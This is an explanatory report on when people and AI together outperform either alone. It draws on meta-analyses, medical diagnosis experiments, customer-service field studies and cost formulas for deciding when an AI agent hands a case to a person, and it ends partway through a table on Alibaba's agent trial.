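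### What hundreds of experiments found

Experiments score people in different units, such as the share of correct answers or a grade for quality. To pool them, researchers convert each result into an effect size, here Hedges' g:

g = (average score with AI − average score in the comparison) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. The full formula also includes a small correction for experiments with few people. For example, if workers average 70 points alone and 76.4 with AI, and the standard deviation is 10, g is 0.64. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average worker with AI does better than about 74% of workers without it. A negative g means the combination did worse.

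*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, which produces text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) explains that AI agents do nearly all the work of the update, from finding papers to extracting the numbers.

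| | 2024 | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| g against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Effect sizes behind that figure | 370 | 1,955 |
| g against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect sizes behind that figure | 370 | 171 |

People with AI did clearly better than people without it, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The two analyses agree, though they share almost no studies.

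The update's finding on synergy is based on only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes. These come from the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, which may differ from the rest. Without eight outlying experiments, the figure shrinks from −0.35 to −0.20. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers' own final checks covered only 30 papers at each stage.

The comparison is also demanding because it sets the combination against whichever did better in the test, the person alone or the AI alone. If a shop's workers and its AI were equally good, luck would put one of them slightly ahead in any test, and the combination would have to beat that one's score. This probably makes the combination look a little worse on average than it should. A firm that doesn't know whether its staff or its AI is better also can't simply choose the better one.

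### Who was better to begin with

In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

In one set of experiments, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. In each task, people saw the AI's answer and then made the final choice, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. When it was to identify birds in photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves.

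This evidence weakens the claim that people should keep making decisions because they decide better, at least where AI now outperforms them. But the experiments mostly scored answers against a known standard, so they offer little guidance on how to weigh one kind of mistake against another.

Synergy also varied with the kind of task. The 2024 figure was −0.27 when people chose between fixed options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two was unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain on creative tasks could have been.

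In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI both worked on the whole problem. Giving them separate sub-tasks might work better, but only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis set such a division in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 update, experiments that divided the work showed more augmentation and more synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because they examined many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and because those experiments may have differed in other ways.

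### What synergy requires

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives the condition for synergy mathematically. This helps explain why one pair of person and AI succeeds and another fails, which an average over experiments does not. The model covers questions with two possible answers, such as whether a claim is genuine. A person and the AI each judge the case, and someone (usually the same person) makes the final decision.

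Assume first that when the person and the AI agree, the final decision follows them. It can then differ from the AI's answer only where the two disagree and the person's view prevails. Each time the person is right in such a case, the pair gains one correct decision compared with the AI alone. Each time the person is wrong, it loses one. Therefore:

pair's accuracy − AI's accuracy = share of cases rightly overridden − share wrongly overridden

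The pair beats the AI only if the first share is larger. This condition is called human correction: when a person's view prevails over the AI's, the person is right more often than wrong. The same reasoning applies to the comparison with the person alone:

pair's accuracy − person's accuracy = share of cases where the person rightly gave way − share where the person wrongly gave way

Synergy requires the person and the AI together to be more accurate than either is alone. If the AI is more accurate than the person, human correction only has to make the pair more accurate than the AI. The insurance reviewer overturned too many correct refusals to meet this condition.

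A person who is less accurate than an AI overall can still improve its decisions. For example, a service worker who would get only 60% of claims right alone could improve on an AI that gets 95% right, if the worker overrides it only when they know a decisive fact, such as that the delivery van caught fire.

### Two endoscopy studies

Campagner and colleagues applied the condition to seven medical studies and published their counts, so the arithmetic can be checked. In one study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in the bowel from 504 video clips using a real AI tool. In another, doctors and other medical professionals assessed the risk of bleeding from 30 short videos with simulated AI support. In both, participants recorded their own judgement before they saw the AI's.

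| Number of judgements | Bowel growths (real AI) | Bleeding risk (simulated AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Person rightly overrode the AI | 954 | 410 |
| Person wrongly overrode the AI | 251 | 649 |
| Person rightly gave way | 827 | 376 |
| Person wrongly gave way | 540 | 75 |
| Both wrong, final decision right | 245 | 4 |
| Both right, final decision wrong | 173 | 53 |
| All judgements | 10,580 | 5,149 |
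| **Accuracy** | | |
| Person alone | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| AI alone | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Person with AI | 0.80 | 0.78 |

When judging the bowel growths, people rightly overrode the AI 703 more times than they wrongly did, a difference equal to 6.6% of all judgements. Giving way to the AI helped them 827 times and hurt them 540 times. People and the AI together did better than either alone.

The table also shows that the starting assumption was only roughly true. In 418 cases, people changed their answer even though the AI had given the same one. These changes helped slightly more often than they hurt, adding 0.7 percentage points to the pair's lead over the AI and bringing it to 7.3 points.

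In the bleeding study, people wrongly overrode the AI 239 more times than they rightly overrode it, which put their score with the AI 4.6 points below the AI's own. They lost another point by abandoning answers they and the AI had agreed on. The AI still helped people, who gained far more than they lost when they switched to its answer. The study therefore found augmentation, meaning that people did better with the AI than alone, but not synergy, which would have required them to outperform the AI alone as well.

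The person, the AI or both were right in 93% of the bleeding judgements. Someone who could always tell which to believe would therefore have been right 93% of the time, compared with about 83% for someone who followed the AI in every disagreement.

Synergy appeared in only three of the seven studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the people, and human correction failed each time. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it. Their own counts suggest instead that people corrected the AI too often. In the bleeding study, people kept their first answer in 70% of disagreements, although the AI was right in 68% of them. In the other three studies without synergy, people kept their first answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements.

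All seven studies had people commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's. This is meant to prevent automatic agreement, but most of the studies still found no synergy. Committing first may even make people more attached to their own answer.

Both studies that used a real AI tool found synergy, compared with one of the five that used simulated support. Seven studies are too few to show that using a real tool makes a difference, but it could, because simulated errors may be harder or easier to notice than a real system's.

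### Why people override the wrong answers

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examined how people combine an AI's prediction with what they already know. In the experiment, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients. Sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimated probability of disease, or both. Most of the conditions they assessed have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

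The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their errors by about 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, which is part of the case for leaving interpretation to people, but they were bad at combining it with the AI's predictions.

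On average, radiologists' gains and losses from using AI cancelled out. They improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent, and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. Extra information would not harm someone who weighed the evidence correctly, since they could ignore it.

One of the two mistakes Agarwal and colleagues identify is that radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. In the best-fitting model, they gave it a weight of about 0.26, where 1 would be full weight, and gave their own judgement 0.88.

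The other mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although the AI and the radiologist had looked at the same X-ray. Suppose that 10% of a shop's refund claims are fraudulent, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 9. A service worker notices that the delivery address doesn't match the customer's card, which multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. The AI also gives 31%, based on the same mismatch. Its prediction adds no new evidence, so the right answer is still 31%. A worker who counts it as a second clue multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 9, and arrives at 64%.

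Giving the AI's evidence too little weight reduces this error. With a weight of 0.26, the worker multiplies the odds by 4 to the power of 0.26, or about 1.4, and arrives at 39%, which is still too high. The radiologists made a similar error. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, though combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

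Given how the radiologists behaved, the best policy was to send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction. Agarwal and colleagues calculated this for one type of lung finding, valuing a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. If missing the disease cost less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it cost much more, radiologists should be involved in about half, mostly without the AI's help. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI.

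The AI in this experiment was an image classifier from 2019 that gave only probabilities. A language model can explain which clues it used, and that might help a worker avoid counting them twice. The radiologists had also trained with only 50 examples of the AI's output. But they were professionals doing familiar work, and they were about as accurate as the doctors who had originally read the X-rays.

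### AI that signals its own doubt

People would be better at choosing which of an AI's answers to override if they knew which ones were likely to be wrong. An AI can attach a confidence score to each answer, but the score helps only if it is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For example, an AI that is right 66% of the time and reports 66% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its average accuracy, but its score doesn't help a worker choose which answers to check.

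In *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025), 110 people watched coloured dots for three seconds and judged which colour was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence score and could change their own answer. Four versions of the AI were each right 66% of the time, but their confidence scores differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

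As this measure rose from 0.50 to 0.76, 0.89 and 0.99, people's final accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.69, 0.73 and 0.78. People alone scored about 0.55, so the best version produced clear synergy. A fifth version was right only 55% of the time, but its confidence score separated its right answers from its mistakes almost perfectly. People who used it also reached 0.78, well above those who used a more accurate AI with a useless confidence score. A shop whose staff make the final decision may therefore do better with a less accurate AI if its confidence score is more reliable.

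The dot task was unusually favourable because the researchers controlled how good the confidence scores were, and people learned the correct answer after each of 100 trials. But a service worker may never find out whether a refused customer was honest.

In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. This may be because many of the scores were unreliable, or because people had no better answer when the AI's confidence was low. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people sensibly accepted high-confidence recommendations more often, but their decisions did not improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. It also reports that hedged wording made people accept fewer answers but did not improve their accuracy. Telling a worker that the AI has low confidence about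 whether a photograph shows a defect is useful only if the worker can find out, perhaps by asking an upholsterer.

People's confidence in their own answers also matters. In the experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in a first answer was associated with about 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's conflicting answer. That is sensible only if confident people are usually right, but explanations of the AI's predictions made people more confident without making them more accurate. Explanations did better in the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, where they were associated with greater augmentation, but that finding is also exploratory.

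### Showing people what the AI adds

An explanation may work better if it points to what the person doesn't already know. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, asked 421 people to estimate house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. The researchers disguised two of the six facts about each house so that they meant little to people. One AI used all six facts and another used only the four people understood, but the two AIs were about equally accurate.

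People's average error fell by 6.2 percentage points with the AI that used the disguised facts, slightly more than the 6.0 points with the other AI. How the researchers explained the estimates made a larger difference. A standard explanation, which listed how much each fact had raised or lowered the estimated price, worked no better than none. When the researchers also highlighted the facts that gave the AI information missing from people's own guesses, the error fell by 6.9 points instead of 5.9.

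This addresses the radiologists' double counting because it separates new evidence from evidence the person has already used. For a refund claim, the screen might highlight that the customer's card was reported stolen yesterday, but not the address mismatch the person has already considered. However, Guo and colleagues designed the task so that the AI would have something to add, and the improvement they measured is augmentation.

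They also analysed an earlier study of deepfakes (fabricated videos). The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and people's own judgements about 15%. The decisions people made after seeing the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, so they left out most of the information in those predictions.

### Advice or conversation

In most of these experiments, the AI gave an answer and the person accepted or rejected it. A conversation lets the person ask why, supply a missing fact or point out a mistake. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with a language model.

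People alone got 55.5% right. OpenAI's GPT-4o alone got 71%, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B got 39%. Chatting with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and chatting with Llama raised it by an estimated 16, after adjusting for question difficulty. People with either model did better than that model alone. They also improved on questions that the AI could not answer by itself, so they did more than copy its answers.

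Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an experiment in which 1,621 people received AI advice with explanations but could not reply. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the improvement possible if they had always known whether to trust the AI or themselves. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The two experiments used different tasks and different AI, so conversation may not explain all of the difference in results.

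Skill at working with AI was also partly separate from skill at the task. The people who did best alone often did best with AI too, but at least 38% of the variation in how well people worked with AI was unrelated to how well they did alone. People who were better at working out what the AI knew got more from it. A firm that picks its best unaided claims handlers to supervise an AI may therefore miss some of the people who would supervise it best.

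GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B are far behind today's models, which would probably leave people fewer mistakes to correct.

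## What AI suggestions do for service workers and their customers

Service workers often talk to several customers at once, whereas participants in most experiments on people working with AI had no one waiting for a reply. Three field studies followed workers who received suggested replies from an AI assistant and decided what to send. All three measured augmentation but not synergy, because none tested the AI alone.

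### What the assistant learns and what the worker sees

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a large American software company. The workers, most of them in the Philippines, answered small businesses' questions about matters such as payroll. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, much of it spent finding out what was wrong.

The assistant's supplier started with one of OpenAI's GPT language models and trained it further on past support chats. Labels showed whether the worker had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the software company considered that worker a top performer. The model could then learn habits associated with good results, even if nobody had written them down. For example, strong workers often asked more questions before diagnosing the problem. The supplier also trained the model to prefer replies that showed empathy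 and pointed to the right technical documents.

During a chat, the system showed suggested replies and links to internal documents to the worker but not to the customer. The suggestions took account of the conversation so far, which mattered when the right answer depended on the customer's version of the software. For example, a customer who could not track employees' hours on business trips needed to upgrade if they had the standard version, but had a fault to diagnose if they had the premium version. The worker could send a suggested reply, change it or ignore it. When the system had too few similar chats to learn from, it suggested nothing.

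### Fifteen per cent more problems solved

Most workers who used the assistant got it between autumn 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT appeared. Only two people could give the training, so members of the same team started at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare workers who had just received the assistant with those who had not, after adjusting for each worker's usual performance and growing experience.

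Workers with the assistant solved 0.30 more problems per hour, a 15% increase from the earlier average of 1.97. Most of the gain came from speed, as chats became 3.7 minutes shorter and workers handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which could have been due to chance, and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

Managers decided when each worker started, so the comparison would be misleading if they had favoured people who were about to improve anyway. But 22 workers the company had picked at random for an earlier pilot improved by a similar amount.

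The gains were uneven. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked workers on a combined measure of speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction. With the assistant, the lowest fifth solved 36% more problems per hour, while the highest fifth solved no more than before. Customers of the highest fifth were also slightly less satisfied and slightly less likely to have their problem solved. After two months, newcomers who had the assistant from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour, a rate that workers without it took eight to ten months to reach.

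Customers also became friendlier. The share of chats in which they asked for a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6%, which suggests they had more confidence in the person they were talking to.

### What workers learned from it

Workers may have become faster because they were learning, or just because they were copying the assistant's suggestions. The researchers could use the assistant's occasional outages to tell which. In September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle.

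During these outages, workers who had used the assistant for only a month were not much faster than before they got it. After three months they were faster, even though they had no suggestions to copy. This improvement appeared among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. One explanation is that workers have to send an unfamiliar kind of reply to learn how customers respond to it. However, the estimates are imprecise, and the workers who followed the suggestions may simply have been keener to learn.

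The assistant reduced chat time most for moderately rare problems, by 14%. The reduction was about 10% for payroll and account access, which made up half of all chats, and 11% for the rarest tenth of chats. Workers already knew how to handle common problems such as password resets, so even a perfect suggestion saved them little time. For the rarest problems, the system had few examples to learn from. Moderately rare problems came up often enough across the company for the system to learn from them, but too seldom for any one worker to get much practice.

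A comparison between individual workers supports this. Among problems that were equally common overall, chat time fell by 15% for the problems a worker had seen least often and by 10% for those they had seen most often.

### Having the assistant and using it

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and fully randomised test on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao. It involved 5,940 service workers with less than a year in the job, who handled refunds, exchanges and similar problems after a purchase. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them had an AI assistant that showed two lines of text, one naming the customer's problem and one proposing a solution. Workers could send these with one click, edit them first or ignore them.

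Many workers ignored them. On an average day, a worker with the assistant used a suggestion in 29% of chats. About 18% of workers never used one, while 6% used one in every chat. Comparing users with non-users would be unfair to the assistant, because workers with lower customer ratings used it more. The random assignment gets around this. Dividing the effect of having access by the amount of use that access caused gives an estimate of the effect of use:

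effect of use = effect of access / increase in use

Access to AI suggestions raised the average rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. In the ratings data, it also raised the share of chats in which workers used suggestions by 22.8 percentage points. Going from using suggestions in no chats to using them in every chat would therefore raise a worker's average rating by an estimated 0.042 / 0.228 = 0.184 points.

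| Measure | Typical level | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | 466 seconds | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | 3.46 | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Repeat contact within three days | 38% | No change | No change |

The method assumes that the assistant doesn't affect workers who never use it, and Ni and colleagues found no significant change among those workers. The effect of use applies only to workers who took up the assistant when offered it, so requiring the others to use it might have different results. For a firm deciding whether to buy such a tool, the effect of access is more useful, because its own staff will also ignore some of the suggestions.

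Workers were not very good at choosing which suggestions to ignore. Those with the highest earlier ratings used a suggestion in 19.7% of chats where the AI's category for the problem matched the one they recorded at the end, and in 15.5% where it did not. For those with the lowest ratings, the figures were 40.4% and 37.0%. This test is crude because it relied on keywords and often counted harmless lines such as "How may I help you?" as mismatches. Still, it gives little evidence that letting workers decide filtered out many of the AI's mistakes.

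### Happier customers with the same problems

The assistant improved ratings, but customers were no less likely to return with the same problem. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules on what a worker could offer stayed the same. A worker with the assistant could recognise a refund dispute sooner and explain the next step more clearly, but could not approve a refund that the rules excluded.

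Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas ran a year-long experiment with 138 service workers and more than 250,000 conversations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, workers with AI suggestions replied 22% faster, and their messages showed more empathy. Customers who wanted to cancel a subscription ended the chat in a noticeably better mood. The mood of customers complaining about the same problem for a second time hardly improved, because the cause was often a recurring delivery fault that a reply couldn't fix.

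Fast replies could even do harm. Customers at this company sometimes began with a chatbot that failed to understand them. If a worker then answered very quickly, they suspected they were still talking to a machine, and a slower reply improved their mood. The *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* show that workers were slightly less likely to use an AI suggestion after such a failure. They may have sensed how customers reacted to fast replies, or they may simply have trusted the AI less themselves.

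The Taobao assistant also led customers to write shorter messages, send fewer pictures and more often just agree with the worker. This saves them effort when the AI has already found the problem in the order records. But in a dispute like Miss C's, a photograph of the armrest could be the best evidence, and a confident early diagnosis might stop a customer from sending it. Repeat contact did not rise on Taobao, so there is no sign that this happened often.

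Suggestions worked better for customers than full automation did. In Alibaba's later experiment, a supervised AI agent made service faster but did not improve customers' experience, according to the Tuck School of Business's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*.

### The best workers and their other chats

Ni and colleagues divided the Taobao workers into fifths by the ratings they had received in the four weeks before the experiment. The results differed greatly between them:

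| Group by earlier ratings | Chats in which they used a suggestion | Rating before | Rating with the assistant | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.81 |
| Second | 25% | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.19 |
| Middle | 22% | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.08 |
| Fourth | 18% | 3.64 | 3.67 | −0.02 |
| Highest fifth | 18% | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.28 |

Among workers in the highest fifth, repeat contact also rose by 0.9 percentage points. These workers identified problems a little faster with the assistant, but their chats did not get shorter.

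Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted how these workers juggled their chats. A Taobao worker handles two to three customers at a time. If a worker's next message went to a different customer, the researchers counted the worker as away from the first chat until they returned to it. Using the assistant increased time away by an estimated 27% for the highest fifth, whereas most other groups spent less time away. The highest fifth's replies slowed by 9% overall, and by more in the later stages of a chat, when the assistant had little left to offer. Their customers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to come back within ten minutes, but not clearly more likely to after that.

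For example, a worker might be partway through arranging an exchange when a new customer writes in and the AI suggests a reply. The worker can send it with one click, so they turn to the new chat while the first customer waits. If this is what happens, AI suggestions can make service worse for customers who didn't receive them.

The researchers also looked for other causes. The AI categorised problems about as accurately for the best workers as for the weakest. The best workers used suggestions less often and took no longer to decide on them. They also had no more simultaneous chats than similar workers without the assistant. These findings make disruption more plausible, but Ni and colleagues do not consider it proved, and the increase in time away was only borderline statistically significant.

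The harm may also be smaller than it appears. Customers left about 37 ratings per worker in the four weeks before the experiment, and ratings varied so much that luck alone would typically move a worker's average by about 0.3 points. Some workers in the highest fifth had probably had a lucky month, so their ratings would have fallen anyway, and unlucky workers in the lowest fifth would have recovered.

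Comparing workers in each fifth with those in the same fifth who had no assistant would remove this effect. But Ni and colleagues list adjustments only for individual workers and for days, not for each fifth. The estimated gain for the lowest fifth, 0.81, is also almost the same as the rise in its ratings, 0.80, as if similar workers without the assistant had not recovered at all. The assistant probably helped the weakest workers less than estimated, and it may also have hurt the best ones less. The results for all workers together do not have this problem.

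The software company's best workers also showed small losses in quality, which makes some harm to the best workers on Taobao more believable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the suggestions may have distracted strong workers, or led them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. However, the best workers on Taobao came from a group that averaged about four months' experience, and the experiment included no one with years of applied knowledge.

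### What top performers are owed

These results complicate the argument that people should supply the knowledge and AI should spread it. At the software company, the top performers' chats helped to train the assistant, but those workers became only slightly faster, their quality fell a little, and they solved no more problems per hour. They could also lose money. Managers there estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical worker's pay, and said that firms often raise bonus targets when too many people meet them. If the assistant helps other workers meet a target and the firm then raises it, top performers whose results have barely changed will find the same bonus harder to earn.

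It isn't certain how much the assistant helped by passing on the best workers' habits. The strongest and weakest workers wrote more alike after it was introduced, but that could also have happened because both groups sent the same suggestions, whatever their source. Alibaba trained its own assistant on service chats and order details, apparently without singling out top performers. Weaker workers still gained the most, so newcomers may benefit from any competent draft.

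Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether firms should pay workers for the data that trains AI, and think such incentives could become important. They do not design a scheme, but as a rough illustration, suppose a firm employs 100 service workers at 20 euros an hour, and an assistant lets them do the work of 115. The extra work is worth 300 euros an hour, before the cost of the software. If the firm gave a fifth of that to its 20 best performers, each would earn 3 euros more an hour.

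A worker whose old chats go into a training set may never hear about it. By contrast, someone the firm asks to train newcomers knows what they are giving and can ask for time or money in return. The firm could object that it has already paid for those chats, and that companies have always learned from their best staff, but neither point removes this difference.

Paying each worker for exactly what their own chats added to the assistant would be difficult. If 200 people have handled the same payroll question well, leaving out one person's chats would barely change the assistant, though leaving out everyone's might change it a lot. Payments based on each worker's separate effect would be close to zero, so a shared fund would be fairer.

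A firm could also pay workers for new knowledge. One manager told the researchers that some contact centres already have highly skilled workers review AI suggestions and write better ones. Paying for this work would direct experts' time to the rare problems where the assistant helps least, much as Airbnb asked its staff to record knowledge its system lacked. But it would not help people whose past chats the firm has already used.

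The firm also has reason to care about these incentives, because later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from if top performers stop working out their own answers. At the software company, top performers followed more of the suggestions over time, as everyone else did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no decline in the assistant's usefulness during their study. Workers who joined later, and so received a newer version, gained about as much in their first month as earlier workers had.

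Exempting the best workers from the assistant would protect their customers and the supply of original replies. Ni and colleagues only advise firms to consider workers' performance when introducing such a tool, and to tell top performers if their results get worse so they can adjust. Leaving the choice to workers may not be enough, because on Taobao they were already free to ignore every suggestion.

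To exempt its top performers from using the assistant, a firm would have to identify them correctly, and four weeks of ratings would pick out many workers who had merely been lucky. The firm could use a longer record, then switch the assistant off for a randomly chosen half of its top performers. If customers served by that half were happier and came back for more help less often than the other half's customers, the exemption would be worth extending. Alibaba instead gave the assistant to all its service workers the day after the experiment ended.

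## When should AI hand a case to a person?

When AI only suggests replies, a service worker still answers every customer. An AI agent can answer some customers alone, so the firm has to set a hand-over threshold. If the agent's chance of answering correctly is below that threshold, the case goes to a person.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the AI costs a per case and is right with probability p. A service worker costs h and is wrong with probability q, and a wrong answer from either costs the firm L. On average, leaving the case to the AI costs a + (1 − p)L and giving it to the worker costs h + qL. The worker is the cheaper choice if h + qL is less than a + (1 − p)L, which rearranges to:

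p < 1 − q − (h − a) / L

Suppose the AI costs 0.50 euros per case, a worker costs 5 euros, and the worker is wrong 8% of the time. If a wrong answer costs 40 euros, the AI should answer when its chance of being right is above 1 − 0.08 − 4.50/40 ≈ 0.81, so it should answer a question it has an 85% chance of getting right. If a wrong answer costs 1,000 euros, the threshold rises to about 0.92, and the same question should go to the worker.

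The threshold never rises above 1 − q, here 0.92, however large L becomes, because beyond that point the AI makes fewer mistakes than the worker. If a wrong answer costs less than about 4.90 euros, a worker is never worth the extra cost.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler threshold, 1 − (cost of escalating) / (cost of an error), which assumes that the person is always right. For the 1,000-euro case, this threshold would be above 0.99, and the firm would pay workers to answer questions that the AI answers better. A firm therefore has to measure how often its workers are wrong too, preferably on the cases it would hand over. If those cases are hard for everyone and workers get 20% of them wrong, the threshold for a 40-euro mistake falls from 0.81 to 0.69.

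### Why the estimate must be calibrated

The formula works only if p is calibrated. If only 70% of the answers the AI gives with 90% confidence are right, then with a 40-euro loss the AI will keep these cases at an average cost of 0.50 + 0.30 × 40 = 12.50 euros, although a worker would handle them for 5 + 0.08 × 40 = 8.20. Underconfidence also wastes money. If the AI reports 70% confidence but is right 90% of the time, the firm pays 8.20 euros for cases the AI could have handled for 4.50.

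Language models seem to be overconfident more often than underconfident. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks such as predicting whether a lender would approve a loan, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. These estimates were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Accurate averages could hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but they were up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 too high when it judged whether online comments were toxic.

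Estimating success is harder for an AI agent that takes many steps, because a sensible step can still lead to a failed task. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents using GPT-5.1 were overconfident on all five benchmarks, with an average gap of 0.24 to 0.66 between confidence and success. Training can narrow the gap. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) reduced a small model's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 by training it to predict whether the whole task would succeed. Both models are well behind today's best, so a firm would need to test its own.

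A firm can also use its records to correct the AI's confidence estimates. If people check 200 answers that the AI gave with 90% confidence and find 150 of them right, the firm should treat 90% confidence as a 75% chance of being right.

Letting the model decide when to escalate is riskier. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases when its accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano escalated half when its accuracy was 91%. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, and let it reason for longer, its share of correct escalation decisions rose from 65% to 87%. They also trained another model to work out the expected costs step by step. It made almost no mistakes when given the likely accuracy of its prediction, but only about 84% of its decisions were right without that information. Ordinary software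 can do the arithmetic, so the firm's effort is better spent on estimating p.

### When staff are scarce

The formula also assumes that a worker is free. If nobody is, an escalated customer has to wait and may delay others. Calling the cost of this extra waiting k, the threshold becomes:

p < 1 − q − (h − a + k) / L

Suppose 11 cases are waiting for one worker, who spends five minutes on each, and every minute of waiting costs the firm 10 cents in goodwill. A new case will be finished an hour from now, so k is at least 6 euros. The threshold for a 40-euro mistake falls from 0.81 to 0.66, but for a 1,000-euro mistake it falls only from 0.92 to 0.91. On a busy day the AI should therefore keep many more small cases but hardly any more large ones.

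*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) assumes that experts always answer correctly and proves that the best threshold then depends on the backlog. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) also assumes perfect human service, but points out that too much escalation could tire people and make them less accurate. If so, q rises with the queue, which lowers the threshold further.

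In Saketos and colleagues' model, scarce staff also make it harder to learn how accurate the AI is, because the firm finds out whether an answer was right only if an expert checks it. If the first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the firm may stop sending such cases to experts and never find out that most later answers at that level are wrong. Their method avoids this by assuming that the AI is less accurate than its record suggests until enough answers have been checked. It sends experts more cases at first, but takes their queue into account when deciding which to send. In tests on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account helped only when experts were slow enough for a queue to form.

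*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem on social platforms, where people review only the posts that software sends them. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) applies similar reasoning to customer support and argues that a firm must treat how much to rely on its chatbot and where to place its staff as one decision. Service firms have an advantage over social platforms because some customers who get a wrong answer come back and complain. To find the other mistakes, a firm could send a small random share of the AI's most confident cases to a person.

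### Alibaba's AI agent

Alibaba's experiment with an AI agent on Taobao, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, suggests that a case may differ depending on when a person receives it, a possibility that all these formulas leave out.

From August 15 to 31, 2024, 302 randomly chosen service workers supervised the AI agent on standard chats and handled all other chats themselves. Another 345 workers handled every chat without the agent. Both groups were remote gig workers paid by the chat. The researchers compared how each group's results changed from the two weeks before the experiment.

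| Effect of the AI agent | All chats | Standard chats | Other chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chats | 100% | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| Length of chat | −3.2% | −16.8% | −1.8% |
| Repeat contact within seven days | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | No clear change | −0.412 | +0.091 |

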